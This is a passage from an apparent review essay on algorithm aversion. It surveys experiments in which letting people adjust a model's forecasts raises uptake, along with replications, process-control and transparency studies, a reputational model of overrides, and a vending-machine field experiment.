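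The later evidence for the fall in trust is weak. In the 2020 experiment, only the people who made corrections believed that the system was learning from them, so the effects of correcting and believing couldn't be separated. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated them with four groups totaling 107 people, reusing some of the 2020 data. Neither making corrections nor believing that the system was learning had a significant effect on trust. People who made corrections did think that the system had changed more for the worse (p < .05), although its accuracy stayed at 80%. The paper's abstract reports that feedback lowered trust, but the trust ratings in its experiments don't support this. With only about 50 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the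 one found in 2020.

Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could revise the list of five words that had most influenced each classification. Being able to revise the list made no detectable difference to trust either (p = .431 and .226). In every group, people thought the system was becoming more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the task with faces, people had thought the system was getting worse.

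Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting plain mistakes hurts people's view of a system, while giving an opinion on a matter of judgment, such as which words are most relevant, does not. They acknowledge that they didn't vary the type of feedback directly, and that the text system also explained its answers, unlike the face system. Their suggestion helps explain the change in perceived accuracy more than it helps explain trust, which did not differ significantly in any of the three experiments.

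### Other measurements of trust, and trust over time

*Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023) reports three later experiments in which some people could adjust an AI system's recommendations. Those people reported more trust in the system and a better understanding of it, and they followed its recommendations more. Attitude and behavior moved in the same direction, unlike in Studies 1 and 2.

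Experiments differ, however, in what they count as control. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) asked 181 people to rate three fictional job applicants, see an AI system's recommendation and then rate each applicant again. Even the group with the least control could ignore the recommendation, which Zysk and colleagues note is similar to the high-control condition in Westphal's experiments. A second group could also set the system's priorities, such as how much work experience should count. Average weight on advice was .06 in the low-control group and .30 in the group that set priorities, but the difference did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers used to account for multiple comparisons (p = .023 against .0125). They deliberately measured use and not trust, so even a clear difference would not have shown what people thought of the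 system.

People's trust may also depend on whether they can see what their control changes. In an experiment with 76 school students using a learning platform, Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023) found that trust rose when the platform showed students the impact of their control. In the job-applicant experiment, by contrast, the priorities people set did not change the recommendations, which Zysk and colleagues think may have weakened the effect.

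Most of these measurements come from a questionnaire at the end of a short session, which can't show how trust changes as people use a system. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) tracked trust from one interaction with an automated system to the next and found that failures changed it more than successes did. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also collected trust ratings during a series of decisions, to test whether people with high trust go on to accept more wrong recommendations and people with low trust reject more correct ones. If both hypotheses are right, an organization should not simply try to raise its staff's trust in a model, because they would then catch fewer of its mistakes.

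Study 3 is a mild test of how people would treat an adjustable model over a longer period. Participants saw one average after ten forecasts and chose once more. A counselor who used such a model all year would learn how individual students turned out, and each bad miss would probably affect her trust more than a forecast that came close.

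## Why a small amount of control is enough

In Study 2, a model that people could adjust by only 2 percentiles was almost as popular as one they could adjust by 10, and both were far more popular than a model that nobody could change. There are several possible reasons, with different practical consequences. If people want an adjustable model because they hope to correct its errors, a token adjustment may lose its appeal once staff notice how little it corrects. It may keep its appeal if they only want some say in the answer.

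### Correcting the model's errors

Dietvorst and colleagues based their experiments on the idea that if people reject a model because it is bound to make mistakes, they should be more willing to use it when they can change its output wherever they think it is wrong.

On this explanation, uptake should rise, or at least not fall, as the limit on changes widens, and everyone should accept a model they can change without limit. Suppose the model's forecast for a student is 60. A user who can't change it must answer 60. With a limit of 2 they can give any answer from 58 to 62, and with a limit of 10 any answer from 50 to 70. Every answer allowed under a tight limit is also allowed under a wider one, so someone who picks the answer they think most accurate can't expect to do worse as the limit widens. With no limit, they could even enter the forecast they would have made alone.

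How quickly uptake should rise as people are allowed larger adjustments depends on how accurate they think they are. A person may expect their own forecasts to beat the fixed model's by an average of d percentiles. If they can move each of the model's forecasts by at most L percentiles, they can reduce its average error by at most L. Even someone who expects to adjust perfectly will therefore refuse the model if d is larger than L.

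Study 2's results fit this reasoning poorly. Allowing adjustments of up to 2 percentiles raised uptake by 21 points, and raising the limit to 10 percentiles added only 3 more. If correcting errors were the whole explanation, about a fifth of the participants must have expected to beat the fixed model by 2 percentiles or less, while very few expected to beat it by slightly more. People guessing at their own skill in an unfamiliar task would probably be more spread out. Even if sampling error hid part of the effect and the wider limit really added 12 points, about the most that is consistent with the data, that would be 1.5 points for each extra percentile, compared with about 10 for each of the first two.

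The calculation assumes that people thought about the size of the limit, and they may not have. Each participant saw only one limit, so someone who read "up to 2 percentiles" could not compare it with 10 and may have noticed only that corrections were possible. The flat result is therefore good evidence that people did not weigh how much they could correct, but weaker evidence that they did not want to correct anything. An experiment that showed the same person several limits side by side would help to settle this.

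Study 2 tested only limits from 2 to 10 percentiles, but Study 3 gives some evidence about looser ones. After a first round with a limit of 10, 53% of participants chose the same arrangement again, compared with 51% after a first round with no limit (p = .699). Removing the limit did not make the adjustable model more popular. Between 11% and 19% of each group preferred to work without the model, including people who could have changed its forecasts without limit. Those people gave up forecasts they could have ignored, which is hard to explain if they cared only about accuracy.

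### Wanting some say in the decision

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more. Loss of autonomy is a familiar explanation for algorithm aversion. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, Burton, Stein and Jensen (2019) sorted the causes and remedies proposed in 61 articles from 1950 to 2018 into five themes: autonomy in making the decision, users' expectations and expertise, their incentives, how well the algorithm fits the way they think, and differing ideas of what makes a decision rational. They treat these themes as interdependent, and an expert who resents losing autonomy may also think she knows better.

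Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) suggest in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that people may want a say because they value choosing for its own sake, want to be responsible for the result, or want to learn by making their own mistakes. They cite a 2017 experiment in which people gave up some money to make their own choices, a "control premium." They add that these motives are hard to separate in practice, and that some people dislike choosing and would gladly leave it to an algorithm. A limit of 2 percentiles suits some of these motives better than others, because it still lets a person consider each student and give an answer but leaves that person little responsibility for the result.

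In *The ABC of algorithmic aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2023) tested whether control matters more when the decision-maker is an algorithm. Across three experiments, 1,192 participants imagined that either an algorithm or a human expert was investing their money or picking a date for them. Some read that the decision would take effect automatically, and others that they could "choose to follow the advice or not." The researchers also varied how good the expected result was. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate how far they accepted the decision.

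Giving people the final say raised acceptance in all three experiments, by about as much for the human expert as for the algorithm. Only one of the 18 interactions involving the type of decision-maker was significant. In the second experiment, people without control were more willing to use the human than the algorithm (5.07 versus 4.29), while people with control were about equally willing to use either.

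These ratings are hypothetical, and people with the final say risk little by approving of advice they can ignore. The experiments compared complete control with none, so they can't show whether a small amount would have been enough.

In a follow-up, *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen showed about 210 participants in each of three experiments an algorithm and a human expert side by side. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Either one might offer a final say, a better result, both or neither. The table gives the effect of each feature in points on the seven-point scales. For the 2025 paper, it shows how far each feature moved people toward the algorithm when the algorithm offered it.

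| Experiment | Effect of a final say | Effect of a better result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, imagined investment (20% return instead of 2%) | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 2023, the same again | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 2023, imagined date (92% match instead of 57%) | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| 2025, imagined investment (21% return instead of 3%) | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| 2025, real investment of £1 (21% instead of 3%) | Not significant | 2.04 |
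| 2025, imagined date (95% accuracy instead of 75%) | 1.70 | 1.30 |

In the 2025 experiment with real money, participants with a final say could press a button to buy or abort. They showed no clear preference for having that choice, though only £1 was at stake. In the dating experiment, control mattered more than accuracy. People evidently want more say in some decisions than in others, and may want it most in matters of personal taste.

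The investment results are also relevant to Study 2. In 2023, when each person saw a single offer, a tenfold difference in return moved the ratings by about half a point. In 2025, when people saw two offers together, a sevenfold difference moved them by more than two points. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but people seem to pay much more attention to the size of a benefit when they can compare it with another, and the same might be true of the size of a limit.

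### Refusing to rely on the model alone

People may also object to having to rely entirely on either the model or themselves, as participants in the can't-change groups had to. Dietvorst and colleagues warn managers that presenting an algorithm as an all-or-nothing choice is likely to backfire, and that employees forced to use only the algorithm may become dissatisfied or push for a change.

The wording of the options may have strengthened the effect. The fixed-model option included the word "only," which draws attention to what the participant gives up. The adjustable option omitted it and ended with "if need be," which makes the model sound like a starting point. But someone who accepts a limit of 2 percentiles must follow the model almost as closely as someone who can't change its estimates at all.

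If people dislike relying entirely on any outside source, they should also be more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in Study S5, with 2,014 people. Half could use a statistical model's forecasts, and the other half could use those of an earlier participant who was not an expert. The experimenters told everyone that the forecasts they could use missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Within each half, some participants could use the forecasts only as they were, and others could adjust each one by up to 5 percentiles.

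Letting people adjust the forecasts raised the share who chose the other person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%. The two increases are the same size relative to their starting points, since the odds of choosing the outside forecasts rose by a factor of about 2.6 in each case (from 0.27 to 0.69 for the person and from 0.85 to 2.23 for the model). The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = .996).

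People who want to adjust a model's forecasts are not necessarily objecting to algorithms. They wanted to adjust a stranger's forecasts just as much, and even a stranger's adjustable forecasts were slightly less popular than a model they couldn't change. Dietvorst and colleagues connect this desire to adjust forecasts with earlier research in which people gave other people's advice less weight than they should. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) also found no general dislike of algorithms. In its experiment, participants judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct. They did not systematically favor answers they thought came from human economists over those they thought came from AI chatbots, although judging an answer is easier than depending on it.

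Study S5 can't separate a reluctance to rely on one source from the wish to correct errors. Participants knew that the stranger's forecasts were imperfect too, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people wanted to adjust both sources because they expected both to be wrong sometimes. An experiment could separate the two motives by having the model make the forecasts for ten randomly chosen students and the participant make them for the other ten. The participant would rely on the model only in part but could not correct any of its forecasts. If that arrangement were as popular as an adjustable model, the all-or-nothing choice would be the main obstacle to using the model.

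### Showing that the human is needed

At work, other people see whether an employee follows the algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows mathematically that this alone can lead a rational employee to override an algorithm whose forecasts are better than their own.

In Weitzner's theory, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. He is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and he knows which he is, but his manager does not. The worker has a private hunch about the outcome. The algorithm's prediction is right more often than an unskilled worker's hunch and less often than a skilled worker's. The manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's prediction and eventually the outcome, but never the worker's hunch. The worker cares only about how likely the manager thinks he is to be skilled.

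The most accurate arrangement would be for skilled workers to follow their own hunches and unskilled workers to follow the algorithm. This can't last, because every unskilled worker would want to override the algorithm too. Only skilled workers would override it under this arrangement, so a manager who saw an override would be certain that the worker was skilled, even if the prediction turned out wrong. If skilled workers were right 62% of the time, a manager who saw a worker follow the algorithm and be right would put the chance that the worker was skilled at only 0.62 ÷ 1.62, or 38%.

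As more unskilled workers override, an override says less about skill. The process settles where an unskilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm gains as much by following it as by overriding it. He then follows it only some of the time. Call that share γ, and let the skilled worker, the unskilled worker and the algorithm be right with probabilities s, u and a. The average accuracy of the workers' predictions is

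½ [s + (1 − γ)u + γa]

In Weitzner's example, half of a firm's workers are unskilled and predict correctly 55% of the time (u), compared with 60% for the algorithm (a) and 62% for skilled workers (s). When unskilled workers disagree with the algorithm, they follow it only 1.5% of the time. The firm's predictions are therefore right 58.54% of the time, barely more than the 58.5% it would achieve without the algorithm. It would achieve 60% by using the algorithm alone and 61% if everyone used the algorithm efficiently.

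The loss is so large because the algorithm is only slightly better than the unskilled workers. With values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90, the same equations give a γ of about 45% and an accuracy of about 77%, above the algorithm's 75% but below the 82.5% that efficient use would achieve. Weitzner also proves that unskilled workers override more as the algorithm becomes less accurate. Overriding then reduces their accuracy less, and it makes them look more skilled because skilled workers also disagree with the algorithm more often.

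This theory can't explain the results of the 2018 experiments, since no manager was judging the participants' skill. Weitzner limits it to cases in which following the algorithm hurts a person's reputation. As some evidence that it can, Weitzner cites a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used a computerized aid. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that experts may resist an algorithm even when no one is observing them, because deferring to it would mean admitting to themselves that their skill is not unique.

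The theory suggests that a small amount of control may not be enough for professionals. Weitzner argues that when forecasts are numbers instead of yes-or-no predictions, workers signal skill by how far they depart from the algorithm, because skilled workers have the confidence to go further. A limit of 2 percentiles would leave a counselor little room to show her director her skill. If she cares about that, the theory predicts that she would prefer a limit of 10, unlike the participants in Study 2.

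Experimenters could test this by showing a supervisor both the algorithm's forecasts and the final ones for some participants, and only the final ones for others. Weitzner considers hiding the algorithm's forecasts as a remedy, because the supervisor then can't tell who overrode them. But other employees usually build and maintain the algorithm and need to see its output, and the firm would also lose a way to find out which workers are skilled.

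### A control that changes nothing

Another way to test whether people want a say for its own sake is to give them a control that does nothing. *The Illusion of Control*, an interview and online study of settings for social media feeds, found that people were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not they worked. People also often took responsibility when the feed was not what they expected. This could help explain why people in Study 3 who could change the forecasts seemed more forgiving of the results.

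Higher satisfaction with a sham control does not by itself prove that people value control. Hsu and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment with 762 people to address confounds in the earlier work and compare four explanations. People might find the feed better because they expect it to be, enjoy the act of clicking, value being able to take control even if they never do, or like the surprising posts from a random setting. The experiment combined sham controls with feeds in chronological or random order, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of satisfaction across these combinations.

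A forecasting version would need one change, which is to tell participants that their adjustments would appear in the final forecast but that their bonus would depend on the model's original number. Otherwise, since people choose a model before they use it, those who believed that a sham control worked might choose the model in the hope of correcting its errors. With the change, anyone who wanted to adjust the forecasts only to earn more would have no reason to prefer the adjustable model. Study 2 came close to this design because adjustments within its limit of 2 percentiles rarely affected the bonus, but nobody told the participants that.

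## Repetitions of the experiment and tests of other kinds of control

Two later teams tested whether people's preference for an adjustable model depended on something particular to the 2018 experiments, such as the math scores. One team used share prices in a German laboratory, and the other used bicycle rentals online. In both studies, uptake rose by about 25 percentage points when people could adjust the model. Letting people influence how a model is built and showing them how it works have had smaller or less certain effects.

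### Share prices and bicycle rentals

In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked 157 students at a German university to forecast the price of an artificial share in ten successive periods. The price averaged about €100 and depended on four factors and on chance. Students knew which way each factor pushed the price and roughly how strongly. Before each forecast, they learned each factor's current value and saw charts of the previous ten periods.

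A "forecasting computer" made the best possible use of the same information, but it couldn't predict the random part of the price. A forecast within €5 of the true price earned €1.20. The payment fell by 30 cents for each further €5 of error, and an error above €20 earned nothing. Students read that 7 in 10 of the computer's past forecasts had earned at least 60 cents, which meant they were within €15 of the true price.

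Each student chose once, before the first forecast, whether the computer's forecasts or their own would determine their pay. In the group that could not change the computer's forecasts, 23 of 52 students (44%) chose the computer. In a second group, students who chose the computer could adjust each of its forecasts by up to €5, and 36 of 52 (69%) chose it. In a third group, they could instead influence one of the computer's inputs, and 31 of 53 (58%) chose the computer.

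The students who could adjust the forecasts moved them by €2.11 on average, less than half of the limit, as in the 2018 experiments. Their adjusted forecasts missed by €13.52, compared with €13.40 for the untouched ones, so the changes barely reduced accuracy. Students in all groups who relied on their own forecasts missed by €18.28. Letting students adjust the computer's forecasts reduced the average error over the whole group from €16.18 to €15.14, because more of them used those forecasts.

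Bohlen and colleagues ran the bicycle experiment after preregistering it, or publicly recording their plan. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded 20 after two attention checks, leaving 280. Participants used the time, type of day, weather, temperature, humidity and wind speed to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. Hourly rentals averaged 190 and could reach 1,000. Participants knew that the model's predictions were off by 80 rentals on average, and they could earn up to £5 for accurate predictions.

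Of the 92 people who could not change the model's predictions, 47 (51%) chose to use it. Of the 88 who could move each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 65 (74%) did. The other 100 people were in a use-freely group.

The can't-change group's forecasts were off by 128 bicycles on average, the adjust-by-50 group's by 110 and the use-freely group's by 100. Errors also varied less from person to person in the use-freely group (standard deviation 26) than in the can't-change group (57). In the 2018 laboratory experiment, too, people who saw the model's forecasts avoided the largest errors.

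Bohlen and colleagues found that 68 participants were more accurate than the model, and that 67 of them had access to its predictions. They suggest that seeing the predictions helps people notice and correct the model's shortcomings. Luck could also explain the result, because someone who makes small random changes to 20 predictions will beat the model nearly half the time, and 67 is about 41% of the 165 people who could see and change the predictions. The use-freely group's average error was also about 20 bicycles higher than the model's usual error, so people's changes probably made the predictions less accurate overall.

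### How the results compare

Both repetitions were fairly small, so chance could have moved their results a good deal. If a share p₁ of n₁ people choose the adjustable model and a share p₂ of n₂ people choose the fixed one, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

About 95 in 100 intervals calculated in this way would contain the true difference. In the share-price experiment, the proportions were .69 and .44, with 52 people in each group. The difference is 25 percentage points, plus or minus 18, so the true effect could be as small as 7 points or as large as 43.

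The table compares the two repetitions with the experiments from the 2018 paper. The second column gives the largest change people could make, as a percentage of the model's average error. The intervals for the 2018 experiments are calculated as if the groups within each experiment were equal in size.

| Experiment | Limit as a share of the model's error | Chose the fixed model | Chose the adjustable model | Difference in points |
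|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 (math scores) | 57% | 32% | 76% | 44 ± 15 |
| Study S2 (airline passengers) | 116% | 47% | 75% | 28 ± 8 |
| Study 2 (math scores), limit of 10 | 57% | 47% | 71% | 24 ± 9 |
| Study 2, limit of 2 | 11% | 47% | 68% | 21 ± 9 |
| Study S5 (math scores) | 29% | 46% | 69% | 23 ± 6 |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues (share prices) | 37% | 44% | 69% | 25 ± 18 |
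| Bohlen and colleagues (bicycle rentals) | 63% | 51% | 74% | 23 ± 14 |

The average of the two repetitions, weighted toward the more precise one, is an increase of about 24 points, plus or minus 11. That is close to the increases in the original online experiments and about half the increase in the original laboratory experiment. Sele and Chugunova, who used the math scores again, also found that people were more likely to use the algorithm when they could intervene.

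The second column adds to the evidence that the size of the limit matters little. In the airline experiment, people could move a forecast by more than the model's usual error, while the tightest limit in Study 2 was about a ninth of that error. Uptake of the adjustable model differed by only 7 points between the two. Because the tasks also differed, this comparison is looser than the one within Study 2, but it covers a much wider range of limits.

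The repetitions show that the effect isn't limited to math scores or airline passengers. They kept most of the original design, so they don't show what happens when people can decide case by case whether to consult a model.

### Why about seven in ten people accept an adjustable model

Across the experiments, between 68% and 76% of participants chose the adjustable models, while between 32% and 51% chose the fixed ones. The wider range for fixed models comes mostly from Study 1, where the figure was 32% in a can't-change group of only a little over 70 people. In the other experiments, between 44% and 51% chose the fixed model, a range about as narrow as the one for adjustable models. Chance could account for most of the variation in both, so these figures are weak evidence that control brings people up to the same level of uptake however reluctant they were at first.

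Overall, a little under half of participants in this kind of experiment accept a fixed model, and a little over 70% accept an adjustable one. Study 1 may have had an unusually reluctant group by chance, or its participants may have differed from the others in some lasting way. They were students at a selective university forecasting test results, a subject they had reason to think they understood. The German participants were also students in a laboratory, and 44% of them accepted the fixed computer, but they were forecasting an artificial share and had no personal experience to draw on.

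Another way to read the table is to ask how many reluctant people changed their minds. In the share-price experiment, 56% refused the fixed computer and 31% refused the adjustable one. Provided that nobody who would accept a fixed model would refuse an adjustable one, the chance to adjust it won over about 45% of those who would otherwise have refused:

(69 − 44) ÷ (100 − 44) ≈ .45

The same calculation gives 47% for the bicycle experiment, 65% for Study 1 of the original experiments, and between 40% and 53% for the other original experiments. So roughly half of the people who would otherwise not use the algorithm choose to use it when they are given some control.

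The rest are harder to explain, since an adjustable model offers everything a fixed one does and more. Carelessness could account for some of them. If a fifth of participants picked an option at random, half of those would refuse the model, producing 10 of the 25 to 30 percentage points of refusals. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected something similar in the airline experiment because the people who refused an adjustable model made such poor forecasts. Others may prefer to do the task themselves, particularly when only a few dollars are at stake.

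The refusal rate changes with what people are offered and what they have experienced, so a fixed group of people who reject every outside forecast can't fully explain it. In Study S5, 59% refused a stranger's forecasts even when they could adjust them. In Study 3, fewer than 20% refused to use the model in any form after completing a round with it. The 70% level therefore seems specific to situations in which people choose an unfamiliar statistical model after reading a short description and before seeing it work.

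### A say in how the model is built

Process control could raise uptake without the risk that people make good forecasts worse, if an organization offered its staff only choices that do little harm, such as which of two similarly accurate training methods to use. Experiments so far suggest that process control can raise uptake, but that letting people choose a model's inputs may not be enough.

In the third group of the share-price experiment, students who chose the computer could set how strongly its forecasts depended on factor D, which represented the mood of investors. They picked one of four settings, from weak to strong, which then applied to all ten forecasts. Each setting was chosen by at least one student, and the resulting forecasts missed by €13.30, slightly less than the computer's usual forecasts did.

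Uptake was 58% among people who could adjust the input, or 14 points above the can't-change group, plus or minus 19. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result and that a general influence on the process isn't enough. Their experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest. It detected an effect for adjustable forecasts and not for adjustable input, but it was too small to show that one works better than the other. Uptake was only 11 points higher with adjustable forecasts than with adjustable input, plus or minus 18, so the two kinds of control might be equally attractive.

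The average error across the whole group was €15.14 with adjustable forecasts and €15.15 with an adjustable input, even though fewer students used the computer in the second group. This is probably partly luck, because the students who refused the computer happened to be better forecasters in the second group. Judging by the figures, they missed by about €17.75, compared with €18.80 in the first.

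Gubaydullina and colleagues point out that their instructions described factor D as less important than the other three, which may have made control over it seem worthless. But a limit of 2 percentiles also gave people little influence in Study 2, and it still raised uptake by 21 points. Timing may matter more, because people who can adjust a forecast expect to see it first and change it if it looks wrong, while people who set an input must do so before seeing any forecast and can't change the result.

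Cheng and Chouldechova compared the two kinds of control in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023). They repeated an earlier test of outcome control and added groups that could choose which facts went into the model or which algorithm the experimenters would use to train it. A training algorithm is the procedure that finds the model's rule in past records, for example by fitting a weighted sum or building a series of yes-or-no questions.

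Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing the inputs did not. People who had both process and outcome control were no more willing than people who had only one. If the two kinds of control appealed to different people, combining them should have attracted more users than either alone. The result makes more sense if both satisfy the same wish for some involvement, or if both persuade the same people.

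Repeating the test of outcome control only partly confirmed the earlier findings. Cheng and Chouldechova ran their studies on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and they describe difficulties reproducing results on such platforms. In an earlier workshop paper, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), they also warn that involving people doesn't always make them rely on a model more.

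Inattentive participants can make an effect harder to find on one platform than on another. People who click at random choose the model equally often whether or not they can adjust it, so they reduce the difference between the groups. If control raises uptake by 25 percentage points among attentive people and 40% of the sample clicks at random, the measured increase will be about 15 points. The experimenters would need nearly three times as many people to detect that smaller effect equally reliably. Bohlen and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific and found an increase of 23 points, so the effect can appear there at its usual size.

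Another experiment, with 1,840 people on Mechanical Turk, also found no benefit from control over inputs. It reused the airline task from 2015, including the ten practice forecasts that show people the model's errors. Of those who chose without practice, 67% picked the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who had seen the errors. Some participants read that the algorithm could process only four of the five facts about each state and that they could choose which four. Among people who had seen the errors, those given this control picked the algorithm about as often as those without it.

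Giving people only 12 seconds for each forecast worked better, raising uptake after the practice round from 47% to almost 56%, apparently because people under time pressure were less confident in their own forecasts.

Letting people choose an algorithm's inputs might fail because they have to leave information out. In the airline experiment, participants who selected four facts had to omit one, so they may have thought they were getting a weaker algorithm. Choosing between training algorithms doesn't require giving up any information, and people may assume that either option is sound. An experiment could test this explanation by letting people add a fact to the model instead of removing one. If more people then used the algorithm, the problem would be the omitted information rather than control over inputs in general.

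### Showing people how the model works

People may also reject a model because they can't see how it reaches its answers. If so, explaining the model could persuade them to accept it, even if they weren't allowed to change it. Bohlen and colleagues tested this in the bicycle experiment by showing about half of each group how the model worked.

They used a generalized additive model, which replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve:

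forecast = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₆(x₆)

Each f shows how much one fact adds to or subtracts from the forecast at every value. The curve for temperature can rise up to a comfortable temperature and then fall, whereas a linear model has to treat each extra degree alike. Because the model adds up the six contributions, six charts show everything it does.

Among the people who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who had seen the charts chose it (62 of 97), compared with 60% of those who had not (50 of 83), a difference of 4 points, plus or minus 14. People who had seen the charts also made somewhat smaller errors in all three adjustment groups, but the overall difference could have been due to chance (p = .09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would need 1,289 participants to reliably detect such a small effect on accuracy.

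The paper concludes that adjustment reduces aversion more effectively than transparency alone. The results suggest this but don't establish it. Adjustment raised uptake by 23 points and transparency raised it by 4, and the 19-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

The charts may also have been a weak form of explanation. Participants saw them once, before they knew that they would have to decide whether to use the model, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. The charts described the model in general, so to find out why it predicted 300 rentals on a wet Tuesday, a participant would have had to read a value from each of the six charts and add them up. Bohlen and colleagues suggest letting people change the inputs and see how the prediction changes, which may hold their attention better. It would also let people interact with the model without altering its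 actual forecasts.

Explanations can make people less willing to follow a model. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, which owns several lifestyle brands. Its product allocators, who decide how many items to send to each store, received recommendations either from a model they could interpret or from one they could not. They showed less aversion to the model they could not interpret.

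One possible reason is that experts who understand a model can find more in it to disagree with. An allocator who sees that a model relies heavily on last month's sales may remember that last month was unusual. An allocator who can't see this can judge only the recommendation. If this is right, explanations could reduce uptake most among the people who know most about the task. Whether that is harmful depends on how often their objections are correct. The bicycle experiment could not have shown this effect, because its participants had no special knowledge of bicycle rentals.

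### Game partners and written drafts

The models described so far return one number for each case. Other AI systems act alongside a person, and controlling them means deciding how they behave. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) tested this kind of control in a computer game in which a person and an AI partner share a workspace. In one experiment, 116 people played with partners whose behavior they could set, partners with fixed settings and partners whose settings were hidden. Players judged a partner more predictable and more effective when they could control its behavior.

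Choosing a partner's settings is control over the system's general behavior, like choosing a training algorithm, but players could see the effects while they played and correct a setting that didn't suit them. Their judgments may also have been accurate, since a player who chooses the settings knows more about what the partner will do and can match them to their own way of playing.

Changes to a language model's text are harder to limit and measure than changes to a numerical forecast. An experimenter can cap changes to a forecast at €5 or 50 bicycles and measure exactly how far someone has moved it. In a text, changing a single word can reverse a recommendation, while a complete rewrite can leave it intact, so the number of edited words would be a poor measure of how far a person had departed from the model's advice.

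An experimenter could avoid this problem by separating the recommendation from its wording. Suppose a language model drafts a letter to each loan applicant, stating whether the bank will lend and why. One group of loan officers would have to send the drafts unchanged or write their own letters. A second group could edit the wording but not the decision, and a third could edit both. If the second group used the drafts almost as often as the third, that would suggest people accept control over the wording alone, with the decision left to the model. The experiment would also test whether Study 2's finding about small adjustments holds for a kind of system that many people now use at work.

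### Workers who were free to ignore the advice

In the laboratory, following a model takes no more work than ignoring it. Kohei Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (2021) reports a field experiment in which following the algorithm meant extra work, at a company that runs drink vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each machine holds a limited range of products, and the company can learn whether a new drink sells only by stocking it in place of another. Every week until the end of the season, the algorithm chose a selection for each machine, then used the sales to update its estimates for the next choice.

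The algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers who stocked the machines didn't follow it, although the company rewarded them for higher sales. Workers said the main reason was the extra work, according to HKUST (2022), a summary from the business school of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. High performers were more likely than others to ignore the advice.

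The vending machine workers already had complete outcome control, since the algorithm only gave advice and they decided what to stock. In the 2018 experiments, people who could change a forecast freely still moved more than half of the way toward it. Their bonus depended only on accuracy, and typing the model's number was no harder than typing their own. A vending machine worker who accepted a recommendation might have to carry different products and rearrange a machine. That extra work could be a reason to reject the advice, and control over the outcome wouldn't remove it.

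Kawaguchi then gave some workers a form of process control. He asked them to predict how well new products would sell and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. A simplified version of this kind of updating shows what that involves. If the worker's forecast counts as much as k weeks of sales, the estimate after n weeks is

estimate = (k × worker's forecast + n × average weekly sales) ÷ (k + n)

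Suppose k is 2 and a worker expects a new tea to sell 40 bottles a week, but it sells 20. The algorithm's estimate starts at 40, falls to 30 after two weeks, and reaches 24 after eight. The worker's forecast determines the estimate at first, when there are no sales to learn from, and has less influence as sales data accumulate. The algorithm gradually corrects a mistaken forecast, but the mistake can still be costly because the machine may stock a poor product for several weeks.

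Workers were more willing to follow the algorithm once it included their forecasts. The improvement was slight, according to HKUST (2023), a later summary from the same school. It was larger among workers who had more experience, more volatile sales or more decisions delegated to them by the company. High performers, who had been the most likely to ignore the original advice, became more likely than others to follow the revised advice.

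However, the workers may not have changed their minds about the algorithm. When an algorithm starts from a worker's own forecast, it will more often recommend what that worker would have stocked anyway, so even a worker who never read the advice would appear to follow it more often. To separate persuasion from prior agreement, an experimenter could look only at weeks in which the recommendation differed from the worker's stated preference, and check whether workers whose forecasts had gone into the algorithm followed it more often than other workers.

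Even with that uncertainty, the result qualifies the laboratory evidence against control over inputs. The students and online participants had no special knowledge to contribute and could only choose a setting or leave out a fact. The vending machine workers regularly visited their machines and supplied information the algorithm lacked about products with no sales history there. Experienced staff may care more about whether a model uses what they know than about being able to change a setting, and their knowledge could also improve its forecasts.

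## What people's adjustments do to accuracy

More people use a model when they can adjust it, but their adjustments may make its forecasts worse. Dietvorst and colleagues found that accuracy still improved overall among participants who saw only the facts that the model used. People who adjust forecasts at work often have information that their model doesn't use, and the effects of their adjustments are more mixed.

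### The break-even point

As shown earlier, a model reduces the average error over everyone by its uptake multiplied by its advantage over people working alone. Suppose that uptake is u₀ when people can't change the model's forecasts and u₁ when they can. People working alone miss by h on average, the fixed model by m, and the model with people's changes by a. Control then improves accuracy overall when

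u₁(h − a) > u₀(h − m)

Rearranging this gives the largest error the adjusted forecasts can have before control does more harm than good:

break-even a = h − (u₀ ÷ u₁)(h − m)

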